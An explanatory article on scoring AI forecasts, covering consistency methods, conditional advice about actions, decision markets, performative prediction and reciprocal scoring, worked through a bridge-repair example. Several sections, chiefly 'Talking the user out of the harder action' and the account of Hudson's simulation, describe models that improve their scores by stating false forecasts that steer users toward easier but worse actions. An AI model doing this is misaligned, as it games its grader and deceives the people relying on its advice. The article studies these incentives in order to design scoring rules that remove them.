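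Later work had more success. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several training methods that made models' probabilities more coherent, and mentions a 2025 proposal to add a reward for consistency when training forecasters. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) also improved accuracy. They explain why simple adjustments often fail. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Moving both to 45% makes them consistent, but if 40% was right for the smaller margin, the change makes that forecast worse.

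Their system gives a second model the related forecasts and the reasoning behind each. They trained this model on past outcomes, with penalties for inconsistency and for moving too far from the original forecasts. The table shows how each version changed the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system with web search.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% |
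| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% |
| Full method | −9.3% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Full method without the consistency penalty | −9.7% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% |

The full method also reduced the three kinds of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. But removing the consistency penalty didn't hurt accuracy, and replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same question made no significant difference. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from learning to weigh the reasoning rather than from making the forecasts consistent. The method covers opposites, sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, and events that imply one another, but not conditional probabilities.

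## Conditional claims about actions

Much of the advice people want from an AI model is conditional. A council might ask who should repair its bridge, and the model might answer, "If you hire a specialist contractor, the work will finish on time." The council controls whether this condition is met. It can hire the specialist or use its own crew, but not both, so a grader sees the result of only one action, and the advice itself may determine which one.

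### Observed and chosen conditions

Suppose 100 towns have each repaired a bridge. Half of the repairs were simple and half were complex, and towns mostly hired specialists for the complex ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | Simple repairs | Complex repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 10 towns, 90% on time | 40 towns, 50% on time |
| Town's own crew | 40 towns, 80% on time | 10 towns, 20% on time |

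Specialists finished 29 of their 50 repairs on time (58%), and town crews finished 34 of their 50 (68%). The crews look better because they had easier jobs. If all 100 towns had used specialists, 70 repairs would have finished on time, compared with only 50 if they had all used town crews.

Let A be hiring a specialist and E finishing on time. The 58% is P(E|A), the share of repairs that finish on time among towns that hired a specialist. The 70% is P(E|do(A)), the share that would finish on time if someone chose a specialist for every town. A council needs P(E|do(A)) if it doesn't yet know how complex its repair is.

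The void rule scores the advice only for towns that hired a specialist, so the best report is 58%, compared with 79% under the material rule and 29% under the conjunction rule. A model trained on these records under the void rule would learn to state 58% for the specialist and 68% for the crew, and a council that trusted it would pick the worse option.

To reward a report of 70%, the grader needs towns where the choice was unrelated to the difficulty of the repair, as in a randomized trial. Telling the model that the repair is complex also works in this example, because P(E|A) and P(E|do(A)) are both 50% among complex repairs. But this works only if the prompt includes everything that affected both the choice and the result.

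In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D may reduce the risk a little.

Dynomight also imagined a prediction market on two coins, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a given coin lands heads. A normal coin lands heads 60% of the time. A trick coin has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. The organizer flips whichever coin has the more expensive contracts and cancels all bets on the other. The normal coin is the better choice, but traders who expect to learn the trick coin's type before the market closes should pay more for the trick coin. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the organizer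 will flip the normal coin, and they will get their money back. When a user of the forecasting site Manifold ran this market, traders bid the trick coin up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

Hanson, the economist who proposed using such markets to guide decisions, replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when traders set prices, new information then comes out, and someone decides after that. He recommends using prices from just before the decision and letting people who have the decision-maker's information trade. By the same reasoning, the problem would disappear for AI advice if the model knew everything relevant that the user will act on, but users often know more about their situation than they put in a prompt.

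### Talking the user out of the harder action

Suppose the model has information that the council's repair is complex, so the real chances of finishing on time are 50% with the specialist and 20% with the crew. The council takes the action with the higher stated probability, and the grader applies the Brier penalty to the forecast for that action.

If the model's forecasts are honest, the council hires the specialist, and the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the model gives 10% for the specialist and 20% for the crew, the council uses its crew, and the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Nobody tests the false 10% figure. The model's score improves, while the council's chance of finishing on time falls from 50% to 20%. The logarithmic rule has the same flaw, with an expected penalty of 0.69 for the honest forecast and 0.50 for the false one.

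Both rules are proper, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score on a fixed question. But here the forecast also determines which question the grader scores, and some questions are easier than others. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an extreme case in which an adviser paid for accuracy prefers an action that is certain to turn out badly over a better one with an uncertain result.

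Scoring forecasts by how much they improve on a baseline doesn't solve the problem. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for the weaker developer and 80% for the stronger one. An expert believes that the weaker developer's chance is 70% and that the other forecast is right. The expert can earn a reward only if the manager hires the weaker developer, and can make that happen by lowering the forecast for the stronger one below 70%.

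In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) trained small models in a simulation with this incentive. The models predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user favoured the actions with the best predicted results. The models became very accurate about whichever action the user chose, but their accuracy across all eight rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. A model trained only on past decisions can't influence those decisions, but Hudson built the forecasts' influence on the user directly into the training calculation. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce this behaviour.

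### Choosing at random and dividing by the probability

Decision markets pay people for forecasts about each available action, then use the forecasts to choose one. To reward honest forecasts, Chen, Kash and colleagues have the decision-maker choose an action at random, giving each a known probability above zero, and then divide the score by the probability of the action taken.

Let dₐ be the probability of taking action a, pₐ its real chance of success, and qₐ the stated chance. With the Brier score, the expected penalty is

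Σ dₐ × (1/dₐ) × [(qₐ − pₐ)² + pₐ(1 − pₐ)] = Σ [(qₐ − pₐ)² + pₐ(1 − pₐ)]

The probabilities dₐ cancel. The forecaster can't gain by making an easier action more likely, and the penalty is lowest when every qₐ equals pₐ. The table shows the expected penalties if the council takes the action with the higher stated probability 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time.

| Stated chances | No random choice | Random choice, penalty not divided | Random choice, penalty divided |
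|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 50%, crew 20% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.241 | 0.41 |
| Specialist 10%, crew 20% | 0.16 | 0.185 | 0.57 |

Choosing the action at random isn't enough, because the lie still has the lower penalty unless the grader also divides the penalty by the probability of the action drawn. With both steps, the condition is also a chosen one, since the draw depends on nothing about the repair except what the forecasts already reflect. The grader must know the probabilities, but *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) notes that forecasters need only trust that none of them is zero.

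Chen, Kash and colleagues also prove that no scoring rule can strictly reward honesty about every action if there is an action the decision-maker would never take. Two forecasters who disagree only about that action expect the same results from everything the decision-maker might do, so no score can give them a reason to report different numbers.

The drawback is that the council must sometimes take the action it believes is worse. With a 10% chance of using the crew, its overall chance of finishing on time falls from 50% to 47%. A smaller probability reduces this loss, but dividing by it makes the scores noisier, as it does for any unlikely condition. Hudson points out that smaller probabilities require more training data. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of an observable stand-in for each action's results, so that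 the score no longer depends on the decision.

The decision-maker may also refuse to follow a random draw. A manager who has just learned which developer is faster won't want to hire the slower one, and Chen, Kash and colleagues concede that a promise to do so if the draw requires it isn't credible. An AI developer can randomize freely in a simulation, but not when a user is asking which drug to take.

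Hudson avoids the need for random choice by having two forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its ordinary score minus the other's. If both are equally well informed, steering the council to an easier action improves both ordinary scores by the same amount, so neither gains. In the simulation, models trained this way kept improving across all eight actions, and the user's results kept improving too. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

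### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies the general case in which a forecast influences an action and the action influences the outcome. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

An unconditional forecast may have no correct value when people act on it. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%, and distancing always prevents a wave that would otherwise be certain. A forecast above 50% then leads to no wave, and any other forecast leads to a wave, so no forecast can match the true chance. The conditional forecast that there will be a wave without distancing and none with it is correct whatever the officials do.

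Boeken and colleagues prove when such a forecast is sure to exist, given only a diagram of what can influence what. The action must separate the forecast from the outcome. It does so if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome. In the example of the 100 towns, the difficulty of the repair is such a hidden factor unless the forecast takes it into account.

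Ordinary proper scores can reward a false conditional forecast even when a correct one exists. The paper's impossibility theorem applies to essentially any proper score under which some honest forecasts score higher than others. If the grader makes no assumption about how the decision-maker responds to forecasts, some responses will let a forecaster score higher by lying. This holds even if the decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen.

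The forecaster may even gain by giving a false forecast for the action that is taken. In an example from the conference poster by Boeken and colleagues, an event has a 25% chance under action 0 and an 80% chance under action 1. The decision-maker takes action 1 only if the forecast is at least 50% for action 0 and at most 77.5% for action 1. Honest forecasts lead to action 0 and an expected Brier penalty of 0.188. Falsely stating 50% and 77.5% leads to action 1 and an expected penalty of 0.161.

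One of the paper's two solutions is to score the forecaster by the decision-maker's utility, a number for how good the result is. It assumes that the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best given the forecast. Suppose finishing on time is worth 1 to the council and finishing late is worth 0. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.5, and one that leads the council not to hire the specialist has an expected score of 0.2. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to giving an adviser shares in the project. But a forecast that gave a 99% chance of finishing on time with the specialist would also have an expected score of 0.5, because the council would make the same choice.

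Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small proper score for the forecast about the action taken. The added score's maximum must be less than the smallest difference in expected utility between any two actions, so that better accuracy can never make up for a worse choice. For the complex repair, that difference is 0.3. If the added score is 0.2 × (1 − Brier penalty), the model's expected score is 0.65 if it is honest, 0.62 if it states 90% for the specialist, and 0.37 if it steers the council to its crew.

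The grader has to know in advance that the difference is large enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that otherwise, a rule that never rewards bad recommendations can strictly elicit nothing about the recommended action's result except its expected utility. Hudson adds that people often can't specify their utility, and that an action's result may change what they want or whether they can report it honestly.

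The paper's other solution removes the part of the score that depends on difficulty. The expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and steering pays because p(1 − p) is smaller for the crew. If n councils receive the same forecast q and take the same action, and a share s of them succeed, the grader can estimate (q − p)² by

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in s. Suppose 10 councils hire specialists after a forecast of 60%, and 5 of the repairs finish on time. The estimate is then 0.01 − 0.028, or about −0.018. A single estimate can be negative, but on average it equals (q − p)². With several actions, the grader averages the estimates, weighting each by its number of cases.

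This method needs at least two results for each action, so it works better for advice given to many people than for advice about one bridge. It removes the reward for steering but does not penalize it. If every council followed the advice, a model that stated 10% for the specialist and an honest 20% for the crew would have an expected penalty of zero, the same as an honest model.

### Conditionals that never resolve

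Some questions about actions, such as how many lives a policy would have saved, never get an answer. For these questions, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong track records into two groups and scoring each person on how well they predict the other group's median forecast.

The questions are about what would happen if a policy were chosen, so forecasters are told to assume that it starts immediately and everything else stays the same. Without that instruction, someone who believes that mask mandates save lives might still predict more deaths with a mandate, because they expect governments to mandate masks in the worst outbreaks.

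A forecaster who expects the other group to look for the truth will do best by giving an honest estimate. The main objection is that the method rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could win by all saying 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Karger and colleagues argue that the lazy answers no longer win if everyone knows that at least one person will do careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same number.

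A forecaster who knows more than the others may still do best by not reporting it. If she knows that specialists would finish 70% of all repairs on time, but expects the other group to read the raw records and say 58%, her best report is 58%. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups rarely miss useful information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A large group helps with obscure facts, but not with a mistake that most people share. Friends in different groups could also agree on their answers in advance. The researchers would keep the groups anonymous to discourage this.

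In a test of the method, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities that would soon be known, including Covid-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed to match a panel of proven forecasters for prizes, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardized scale where lower is better, their median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. On a second measure, which used five points from each person's range of forecasts, people scored against the real outcome did significantly better than those scored against the panel (−0.61 against −0.51).

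*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this set-up is closer to scoring against a proxy for the truth than to reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted an expert panel's answers rather than each other's. The result is therefore little evidence of whether two groups of equals would settle on the same mistake.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 government policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams' estimates were closely correlated, but the blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* notes that forecasters could get good answers by repeating the results of the best-known paper on the subject. Copies of one language model would probably agree even more readily, since they have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes.
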